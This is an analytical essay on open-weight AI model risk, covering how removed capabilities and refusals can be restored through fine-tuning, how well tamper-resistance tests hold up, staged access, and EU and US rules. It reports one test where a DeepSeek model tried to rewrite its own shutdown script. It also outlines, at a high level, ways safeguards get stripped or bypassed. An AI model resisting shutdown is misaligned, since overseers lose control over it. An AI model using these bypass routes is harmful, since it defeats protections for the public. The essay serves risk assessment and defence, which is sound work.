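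A specialist model can replace the removed capability for many virologists at little risk. Only 0.2% of the viruses used to train Protein Set Transformer infect humans, which is one reason its developers consider it safe. But a vaccine researcher usually needs a model that covers viruses that do infect humans. That researcher could fine-tune a filtered protein model for less than $80, and a university laboratory is more likely than an attacker to have the data and the skill. However, the same training costs a vaccine laboratory as much as it costs an attacker. If a developer raises the cost of restoration to a million dollars, the laboratory can't afford it either.

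Removing a model's ability to find software flaws takes it from defenders as well as attackers, and defenders need to find a flaw before they can fix it. Moonshot argues that open release lets more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get any attention. It removed so little of the capability that most of this benefit remained, along with most of the danger. Removing enough to stop attackers would probably also damage the ordinary debugging that many more people rely on.

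The usual reply is that developers can still serve these users by keeping a complete model on their own servers and giving vetted people access to it. Anthropic does something like this with Mythos 5, reportedly the most capable model for security work. Fortune (2026) reported in July that only a small number of companies could use it, through a programme for finding and patching flaws in critical software. Thinking Machines would go further and let vetted defenders fine-tune a model on the provider's servers, so they could build their own tools while the provider watches for misuse.

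Vetted access works better for virology than for hacking. Vaccine laboratories belong to institutions, and there are few enough of them that a developer could check each one. The people who need help securing software include hospital IT staff, small firms and volunteers who maintain old programs, and many of them would never apply to a vetting scheme. Some also can't send their code to another company's servers, which is a common reason for wanting open weights.

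## Which safety claims can a developer support, and with what tests?

Moonshot made only a limited safety claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its own test roughly supported that claim. A developer that wants to make a stronger claim about an open-weight model needs evidence about what the model could do after other people modify it. The table lists five claims a developer might make, from weakest to strongest.

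| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What defeats it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Tests of the released model, including disguised requests | Fine-tuning that removes refusals | When someone publishes a modified copy |
| As released, it lacks the knowledge | Low scores on tests that are hard to guess, after removing refusals | Signs of the knowledge inside the model | Never for the original files, but at once for a retrained copy |
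| It stays below a stated score after a stated amount of fine-tuning | Many kinds of attack at the full budget, with the best result reported | One better attack within the budget | When new methods or data make the same budget go further |
| Even after worst-case fine-tuning, it adds little to existing models | Equally strong attacks on this model and its rivals | An attack that helps this model more than its rivals | When training methods or the choice of rival models change |
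| Nobody can restore the capability | A proof that covers every possible attack | Any successful attack | It never holds for open weights |

No test can support the last claim. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. At the extreme, an attacker can overwrite every weight, which amounts to training a new model. A developer can therefore claim only that restoring a capability is expensive, and must state the cost.

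A developer needs a lot of testing to support the claim that a model adds little risk beyond that of its rivals. But if the model is weaker than those rivals, the developer can make the claim without removing any of the model's knowledge.

### Refusals and missing knowledge

Refusals are easy to test, and developers often report them. Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July. According to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, but 78.0% on the adversarial prompts in another test, FORTRESS. The company concedes that Inkling sometimes complies when a user sets up a role-play or asks indirectly. Another open model, Kimi K3, helped British and American government testers develop exploits without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by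 a wide margin*.

A test that checks only for statements of refusal can wrongly count a response as safe. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model. The model sometimes said it couldn't help, offered a safer alternative, and then gave an answer that met part of the original request.

Fine-tuning removes refusals. Wallace and colleagues briefly trained OpenAI's gpt-oss further, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general benchmarks.

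Refusals can also make a model seem to lack knowledge it has. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens but outscored GPT-5.5 on those it did answer, though these may have been easier. A developer that wants to claim its model lacks some knowledge should therefore stop the model from refusing before testing it.

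### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

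Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more. This attacker could not afford to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The assumed budget is at least 7,000 times the price of the fine-tuning attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, though OpenAI may have spent less than that.

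For biology, the team trained the model with reinforcement learning on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols with planted mistakes, and let it search the web as it worked. They compared the trained model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
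|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than the human experts on the long written answers but lower on debugging protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Its results did not improve when the model answered the same question many times and the most common answer was used.

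For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges and in five simulated networks. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it never beat o3. No model got through any of the networks without hints.

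Removing refusals and adding web access produced most of the improvement in biology, but they offered less in hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused in the hacking tests and browsing helped it only 4% of the time. It usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

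OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### How far the gpt-oss result goes

The comparison with other open models was uneven, because the team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals. Suppose N is the best score an attacker could get from the new model and E the best from an existing one. The test found lower scores, N′ and E′, so the true difference is:

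N − E = (N′ − E′) + (n − e)

Here n is the capability that testers failed to draw out of the new model, and e is the same quantity for the existing model. Suppose gpt-oss led by 4 points in the test. If attackers could add 3 points to its score and 6 to the existing model's, its true lead would be only 1 point. If they could add 10 points to its score and 3 to the existing model's, its true lead would be 11 points. OpenAI expected most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, which would make its measured lead too large. That is plausible only if OpenAI's own attack came close to the best possible one.

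The researchers did not try training gpt-oss on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered from its pretraining data. They acknowledge that doing so might have achieved more than reinforcement learning, since many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The study therefore shows what gpt-oss could do with its existing knowledge, information it could look up and some specialist training, but not what restoring the missing knowledge would cost.

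METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. One of them concerned the test of published protocols. This test mattered a lot because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests METR considered. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

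METR also asked what score would have counted as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with other models but can't check how close it came to OpenAI's own limit. The study excluded some ways a stronger version could appear. For example, a biology company with more resources might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result, which an attacker could use as a starting point.

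### Inkling, a year later

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study. Four organisations tested Inkling for the company before release. FAR.AI covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Scale AI covered general misuse, Handshake AI covered conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research covered scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found a capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models.

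For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. These versions did about as well as existing open models and gave no new help in these areas. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

The company describes this as an attempt to bring out worst-case capabilities, but its reported training was much narrower than OpenAI's. It removed refusals, which reveals what the model can already do. OpenAI also removed refusals, then trained for biology and hacking. The Inkling study therefore gives little indication of how capable the model could become if someone trained it on either subject.

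Thinking Machines also published its conclusions about weapons and hacking without the scores behind them. The general benchmarks in its model card provide some indirect support for those conclusions. On graduate-level science questions, Inkling scored 87.2%, against 91.1% for the open-weight Kimi K2.6. On command-line tasks, it scored 63.8%, against 82.7% for GLM 5.2, another open model. The company's conclusions are plausible because an attacker could have downloaded stronger models anyway, but a developer whose model was the strongest available could not make this argument. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

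### What a failed attack leaves open

When a developer attacks its own model and fails, it learns that one set of attacks didn't work. A safety claim needs an upper limit on what attackers can achieve, but a test gives a lower limit on the worst case, as Tse and colleagues warn. For a budget B, the number the developer wants is:

S*(B) = max S(a), over all attacks a that cost no more than B

S(a) is the model's score after attack a. Each attack the developer tries can raise its estimate of S*(B), but none can rule out a better attack.

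Trying more attacks helps, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose a tester draws n attacks at random from all those an attacker could afford, and all of them fail. The highest success rate that is still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 4 failed attacks, p is about 53%, so about half of all attacks within the budget might still work. With 40, the number of settings that TamperBench tried for each model-attack pair, p falls to about 7%. Even 7% is not very reassuring, because attackers need only one success and can read about what worked elsewhere instead of choosing at random.

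The tester's skill matters as well as the number of attempts. OpenAI used its own training software, which is probably better than what most attackers have. But Wallace and colleagues say that their datasets were fairly small and did not cover all the necessary skills. The hacking set, for example, contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only simple tools, although earlier work got better results with systems that divide a task among several agents.

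Published weights stay the same while the methods for modifying them improve, so a test result can go out of date without any change to the model. One such improvement is stronger teacher models, whose outputs are used to train the open model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful hacking solutions from a forerunner of o3, and it didn't help. Teachers have since become much stronger. In SecureBio's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken the organisation's virology test. gpt-oss looks less impressive by comparison, but attackers may now have much better teaching material than OpenAI used. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that even a safeguarded teacher's harmless answers can improve an open model, and that newer teachers work better.

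Retrieval is easier to include in a test, and OpenAI did so by letting gpt-oss search the web. But when Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at researching it than one that has it. This comparison is important for models with knowledge removed. They expect that the model without the knowledge might do worse, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do.

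The same survey notes that research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning. Attackers can also merge a model with another, delete some of its weights, store them at lower precision or alter its activations while it runs. Each method can weaken safeguards, and a model that withstands one may fail against another.

### When the test itself is weak

All of these claims rest on a score, and a score can change for reasons that have little to do with danger. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, as O'Brien and colleagues found. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and otherwise falls back on a method that is right with probability g. Its score will be:

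score = k + (1 − k) × g

A model that scores 50% may know a third of the material or almost none of it, depending on how it answers when it doesn't know. If it guesses blindly, g is 0.25 and k is 33%. If it picks the longest answer, g is about 0.46 and k is only 7%.

This can mislead in either direction. An attack that teaches a model to spot the longest answer can appear to restore knowledge. A developer could also train a model that relies on this trick to stop using it, which would lower its score by up to 21 points without removing any biology knowledge. Casper and colleagues worry that the lack of common tampering tests gives developers a reason to game evaluations with superficial safeguards, and a test like this would make that easy.

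Hiding the answer options or dropping guessable questions fixes most of this problem, but the score still measures only which facts a model knows, not what it can do with them.

Proxy measures can also mislead for models that work with genetic sequences. Researchers often judge whether filtering worked by how badly a model predicts viral sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* compared this measure with the ability to predict how severe an influenza strain would be, which is closer to the actual concern. The linear classifier that found signals about viruses in a filtered version of Evo 2 needed only 37 training examples to make useful predictions of severity. Fine-tuning on influenza sequences quickly made the model much better at predicting them, but improved the classifier's predictions only slightly. The model had evidently learned much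 of the relevant information despite the filtering, and its poor sequence predictions had hidden this.

### The strongest claim that *Deep Ignorance* supports

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments provide unusually good evidence for a claim about a stated amount of fine-tuning. A careful version would read something like this:

In tests in 2025, filtering the training data kept a 6.9-billion-parameter text model from learning much of the biology that WMDP-Bio measures. Researchers then fine-tuned the model on 24,453 scientific papers in four separate runs. Each run lasted about 10,000 steps, covered about 305 million tokens and used at most 34 H200 GPU-hours. The model's average score on two corrected versions of the test stayed below that of the same model trained on unfiltered data. The result does not cover other training methods, other data or larger models. The filtered model can also answer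 questions on the subject when a user supplies the relevant text.

The claim gives an average because O'Brien and colleagues plot the mean and spread of the four runs. A worst-case claim would need the result of the most successful run. The claim covers only the training methods they tried because their main attack used a single learning rate, and Rosati and colleagues found that a higher rate can break a defence far sooner.

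The budget is an upper limit because the paper reports about 17 hours on two GPUs without making clear whether that covers one run or all four. Maiwald and colleagues interpret it as covering all four and estimate that a single full run takes close to 10 GPU-hours, or about $50 at $5 per GPU-hour. If it covers only one run, that run takes 34 GPU-hours and costs $170 at the same rate, or $136 at the $4 assumed earlier. These prices apply only if the attacker already has suitable papers.

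The results do not show that nobody could train the filtered model to help with a biological weapon. Scores rose during the attacks, more training might have raised them further, and WMDP-Bio doesn't measure whether a model can help build a weapon. Casper's public remark about the study, quoted earlier, goes too far for the same reasons. O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case.

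A developer could still have said that these models added little to what was already available, because even the unfiltered version contained much less biology knowledge than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone could download. That would have been a sound argument for publishing the models, but it doesn't depend on the filtering.

### What developers leave out

Most developers of open-weight models publish too little for anyone to assess such claims. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular 2025 model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads as of October that year.

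| Safeguard | Models, out of ten, whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and their modifications | 0 |

Some of the developers may have taken precautions without mentioning them. Their reporting on training data ranged from a sentence or two to a dedicated section, and some of it covered later safety training instead of pretraining. Model documentation often omits how much text the developer removed and how much compute the filtering took. Without those details, outsiders can't explain why filtering seemed to work in *Deep Ignorance* but not in gpt-oss.

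Reports on closed models have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a reporting standard with 23 criteria. For 16 of these, at least one report fully or partly met the criterion, so most of the requirements are realistic. But individual reports met fewer. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its account of the published-protocol test.

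Even with fuller reporting, outsiders would have to take the developer's word about the training data. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that could prove a developer excluded certain data without revealing the rest. These methods require far too much computation for models with billions of parameters trained on trillions of tokens, and they work best for simple properties, such as whether a particular document was in the training set. For an open model, the most practical check is for outsiders to test the published weights themselves. But some major developers offer no legal protection for good-faith safety testing, and some obstruct it legally or technically.

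## What does the asymmetry imply for releasing weights?

A developer whose finished model has a dangerous capability can publish the weights as they are, remove the capability and then publish, or keep the weights on its own servers. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a developer that relies on removal needs to know how long the removal will last.

Whoever restores a capability has to pay only once, because they can publish the modified copy. If restoration costs $10,000 and 1,000 people download the result, that works out at $10 per user, and the users themselves pay nothing. Whether a typical attacker could afford restoration therefore matters less than whether anyone who can afford it will share the result. Removal also stops helping once people can get an equally capable model with nothing removed. In symbols:

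protection = min(T_restore, T_rival)

T_restore is the time from release until someone publishes a restored copy, and T_rival is the time until an equally strong model that still has the capability becomes available. A well-funded group that restores the capability for its own use doesn't have to wait for either model, so removal delays that group only for as long as the restoration takes.

### An illustrative example

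The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose restoration is cheap enough for 200 teams around the world, and in any month each team has about a 0.5% chance of doing it and publishing the result. On average, a restored copy then appears after one month. Suppose also that each tenfold rise in the restoration cost leaves only a tenth as many teams. If restored copies appear at an average rate of h per month and the rival model arrives after L months, the average protection in months is:

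(1 − e^(−hL)) / h

| Restoration cost | Teams | Average wait for a restored copy | Protection if a rival arrives after 3 months | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 1 month | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 times as high | 20 | 10 months | 2.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 100 times as high | 2 | 100 months | 3.0 | 5.8 | 21.3 |

If a rival is six months from releasing a model with the same capability, making restoration ten times as expensive adds three and a half months of protection. Another tenfold increase adds only 1.3 months, because the rival's release would end the protection anyway. If the rival is 24 months away, that second increase adds a year. Making a removal expensive to reverse therefore helps a developer most when competitors are far behind or remove the same capability from their own models. If restoration is cheap, protection lasts about a month whatever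 competitors do.

### How soon do modified copies appear?

Within days of a model's release, people publish copies that no longer refuse requests. One such copy of GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from Z.ai, was available about a week after the original (jyn, *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by 11 November someone was advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed.

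This is good evidence that people will republish modified models, but weak evidence of how soon they would restore missing knowledge. Removing refusals is much easier, since Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses. None of the modified models Stokel-Walker describes is a filtered model that someone has taught the missing subject. Probably few people have had a reason to try, since models that never lost the knowledge are easy to find.

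The wait for a restored copy therefore depends on the method of removal. Reversing ordinary unlearning takes so little computing that a developer should expect a restored copy about as soon as a copy without refusals, at least for subjects with public training material. Restoring the filtered protein models with public data cost less than $80. Nobody knows how long the wait would be for a language model with thoroughly filtered data. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost little and didn't fully work, but few people had any reason to continue it.

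A hosting site could lengthen the wait by refusing to distribute restored copies. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for unauthorised access, and in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not tell Stokel-Walker why. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told him that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between doing so and distributing such models on a mass scale. Takedowns can keep restored models away from ordinary users for a while, but they don't affect copies people have already downloaded.

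### How soon does a rival catch up?

If a developer publishes a model that matches the best closed models but has one capability removed, an open model with nothing removed should catch up after about the usual lag between closed and open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. It compared the date of each major open release with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured the lag in hacking, using cybersecurity tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

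| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | Overall score, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Raschka | Overall score, DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days at release |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures suggest that removing a capability from a leading model could gain roughly two to seven months. The lag grows daily until the next strong open model comes out, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in early November and 93 a month later. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A company that published such a model immediately would have a longer lead.

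In a recent example from hacking that fits this range, an open model nearly caught up with Claude Mythos Preview in four or five months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Z.ai released the open model, GLM-5.3, in August. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

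For most developers the wait is much shorter, because their models are not the strongest. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already scored higher on Moonshot's hacking test than the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released. By that measure, cutting K3.1 Pro's hacking skills caused no delay.

The wait could also be shorter than the lag suggests if attackers combine models. A strong model that lacks knowledge of a subject can plan and write code while a weaker open model supplies the missing facts. Retrieval and distillation both make this plausible, although nobody has measured how well such a pair would perform. The wait could be longer if competing developers also removed the capability. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the hacking ability of their most advanced models because of the risks of open weights, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Such removals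 lengthen the wait only if nearly all developers take part, and only for abilities that already published models lack.

Removal therefore has the best chance of justifying a release when the model is the strongest of its kind and the developer has thoroughly filtered out a subject made up of rare facts. Even then, the developer should plan on the removal lasting months. If the developer relied on ordinary unlearning, it should decide whether to release the model as if nothing had been removed.

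### Reasons to publish and reasons to wait

Researchers learned much of what they know about removal from open models. Thinking Machines says researchers found that refusals were shallow only because they could study the weights directly. Open weights also let a hospital or law firm run a model without sending confidential data to another company. They cost less to use, and they reduce the power of a few large companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Defenders can also use open models to inspect their own software and can adapt the models to that job.

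Most of these benefits remain if the developer removes a narrow subject such as hazardous virology. Some don't need a leading model. Mozilla's examples include speech models for Māori and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone with no signal. These examples are good reasons to publish models of that kind, but they don't help much in deciding whether to publish a model that can break into computer systems.

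The main argument for withholding weights is that a developer can still release them later but can't take them back once they are published. While the model stays on its servers, the company can screen requests and close accounts. The delay also helps if defenders make use of it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. It also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's own safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

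A delay of a few months probably helps more in software than in biology. A company can patch a flaw within days of learning about it, whereas developing new vaccines and improving outbreak detection take much longer. A short delay in the spread of biological knowledge still postpones harm, but it doesn't leave enough time to prepare.

There is little public evidence so far of how much harm open models do. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, as summarised by Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. By the end of the month Lambert was less comfortable. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people had named "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though he also thought the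 rush to patch software looked like the system working.

Neither observation is conclusive. The number of disclosures doesn't measure attacks, and many disclosures may come from defenders using closed models. A missing attribution is also weak evidence, because a model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no records with a provider. The most vocal participants also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive wants more open American models, sells the chips that run them.

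### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that sets out a procedure for deciding whether to release weights. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but said it would approve hosted services and downloadable weights separately. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the policy's conditions.

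| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, safeguards that preferably still work after release, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, approval by an ethics committee |
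| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

Tests without guardrails can give very different results. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of test runs without the filters on the provider's servers and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Switching off the filters tests the model as people download it, but someone could still make it more dangerous by fine-tuning it. A developer that relies on removing capabilities also needs to test for that.

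刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that if a model falls short of the safety standard, DeepSeek will withhold its weights and adjust it. Removing a dangerous capability is one way to adjust a model. 程 lists filtering the pretraining data among DeepSeek's safety measures, and 观察者网 reports that the company will change training data or methods when safety results are unsatisfactory.

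This could reward developers for removing capabilities that are easy to restore, because the removal can move a model into a lower tier. On Moonshot's hacking test, for example, the cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered its score from just above that of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to just below it. If V4.1-Flash was the strongest open model, the cuts would have moved K3.1 Pro from at least L2 to L1, where it would have needed neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. Assigning tiers by what a model can do after fine-tuning would prevent this.

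DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it hasn't committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins, so outsiders would have to trust its verdict on the most capable models. 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments will always hold when safety conflicts with business. It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. On 4 December 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, leaving only copies that readers had saved, but gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews' 5 December account still treats the policy as in force and does not mention the removal.

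### Does each release raise the baseline for the next?

The tiers are a version of the marginal-risk argument, which is sound for a single release decision. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, keeping the weights private deprives honest users of a good model and prevents almost no harm. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this reasoning when it released Inkling, and OpenAI used it alongside its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

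The usual objection is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose each developer releases a model only 5% more dangerous, on some agreed scale, than the most dangerous open model available. After ten releases, the most dangerous open model is 63% more dangerous than the one at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

DeepSeek's L1 tier avoids this problem because a model weaker than the strongest open one can't raise the maximum. Releases in L2 and L3 do raise it. The tier boundaries also move whenever any company releases a stronger open model. In April, a model that succeeded in 49 of Anthropic's 410 exploit attempts would have belonged in L2, since no open model was known to come close. After GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50, the same model would have belonged in L1. Withholding it would then have prevented less, even though the model itself was no safer.

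There are two ways to stop the baseline from rising indefinitely. One is to set a fixed limit that doesn't depend on what competitors have published, which is the purpose of DeepSeek's red lines. The other is to count the total effect of successive releases as well as the effect of each. According to 程, DeepSeek says it will record both effects. Neither method will restrain a company much if only its own staff can see the results, and one company's limit doesn't stop another from exceeding it.

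Comparing maximum ability also misses risks that come from making an existing ability easier to use. GLM-5.3-Flash runs on hardware that costs about $5,000 to $15,000, by jyn's estimate, so people who can't run a much larger model can use it. It could add risk even if a stronger model were already public. When assessing Inkling, Thinking Machines considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use. The company called a finding that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

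A marginal-risk argument also has to account for how people access the rival model. The provider of a monitored closed model can refuse requests and ban users, so that model is not equivalent to a downloadable one with the same score. A developer therefore can't justify publishing weights just by pointing out that a competitor sells similar abilities through a website.

### How EU and US rules treat open weights

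The European Union's AI Act allows developers to publish weights, and Article 53 exempts them from two documentation duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

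The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing capability removal. Under the code, developers should build safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they distribute the model. A developer releasing open weights would find it hard to meet that standard with refusals alone.

People who modify a published model can also become responsible for it, but the threshold is high. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 0.055%, about 600 times less than that threshold. For a model trained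 with 10²⁵ operations, a third of the compute would cost about $9 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier. An attacker could therefore restore a dangerous capability, which may well change a model's systemic risk, and stay far below the compute threshold.

Article 93 also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider of open weights can stop offering the files but can't recall other people's copies.

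US federal policy has mostly favoured open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, and recommended monitoring the risks. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models. In the summer of 2026 US policymakers debated banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

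California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 regulates the largest developers and has no exemption for open weights. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning, and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But the act counts someone as a frontier developer only if they used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves, so it doesn't cover a person who downloads a model and restores a capability with little compute. Using the restored model for a crime would still be illegal, but the duty to prevent restoration falls on the original developer, who can do little about it after publishing the weights.

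## Can staged access keep the advantage with the developer?

Most of the cheap attacks in the published experiments begin with downloading the weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers blocks those attacks and can watch for others. Under staged access, the developer gives up that control gradually. This favours the developer while it hosts the model, but it does not make the removal of a capability last longer once the weights are public.

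### What the developer gives up at each stage

Thinking Machines published a staged-access plan in July 2026, about two weeks after it released Inkling. A small group would first be able to use a stronger model, but only by sending it requests. The company would then open the model to the public under monitoring, and might eventually publish the weights. Before publishing them, it could offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on the provider's servers, and let vetted safety researchers study the weights directly.

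| Stage | Ways to restore a capability | What the developer can see | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Retrieval, prompts that get past safeguards | Every request and answer | Accounts, features or the whole model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus training on a customer's data | Training data, the tuned model and its later use | The same, plus the tuned model |
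| Weights for vetted organisations | Every method, for the recipients and anyone they leak to | What the recipients report | Permission to use the files, but not the files |
| Public weights | Every method, for anyone | Modified copies that people publish | Only its own download page |

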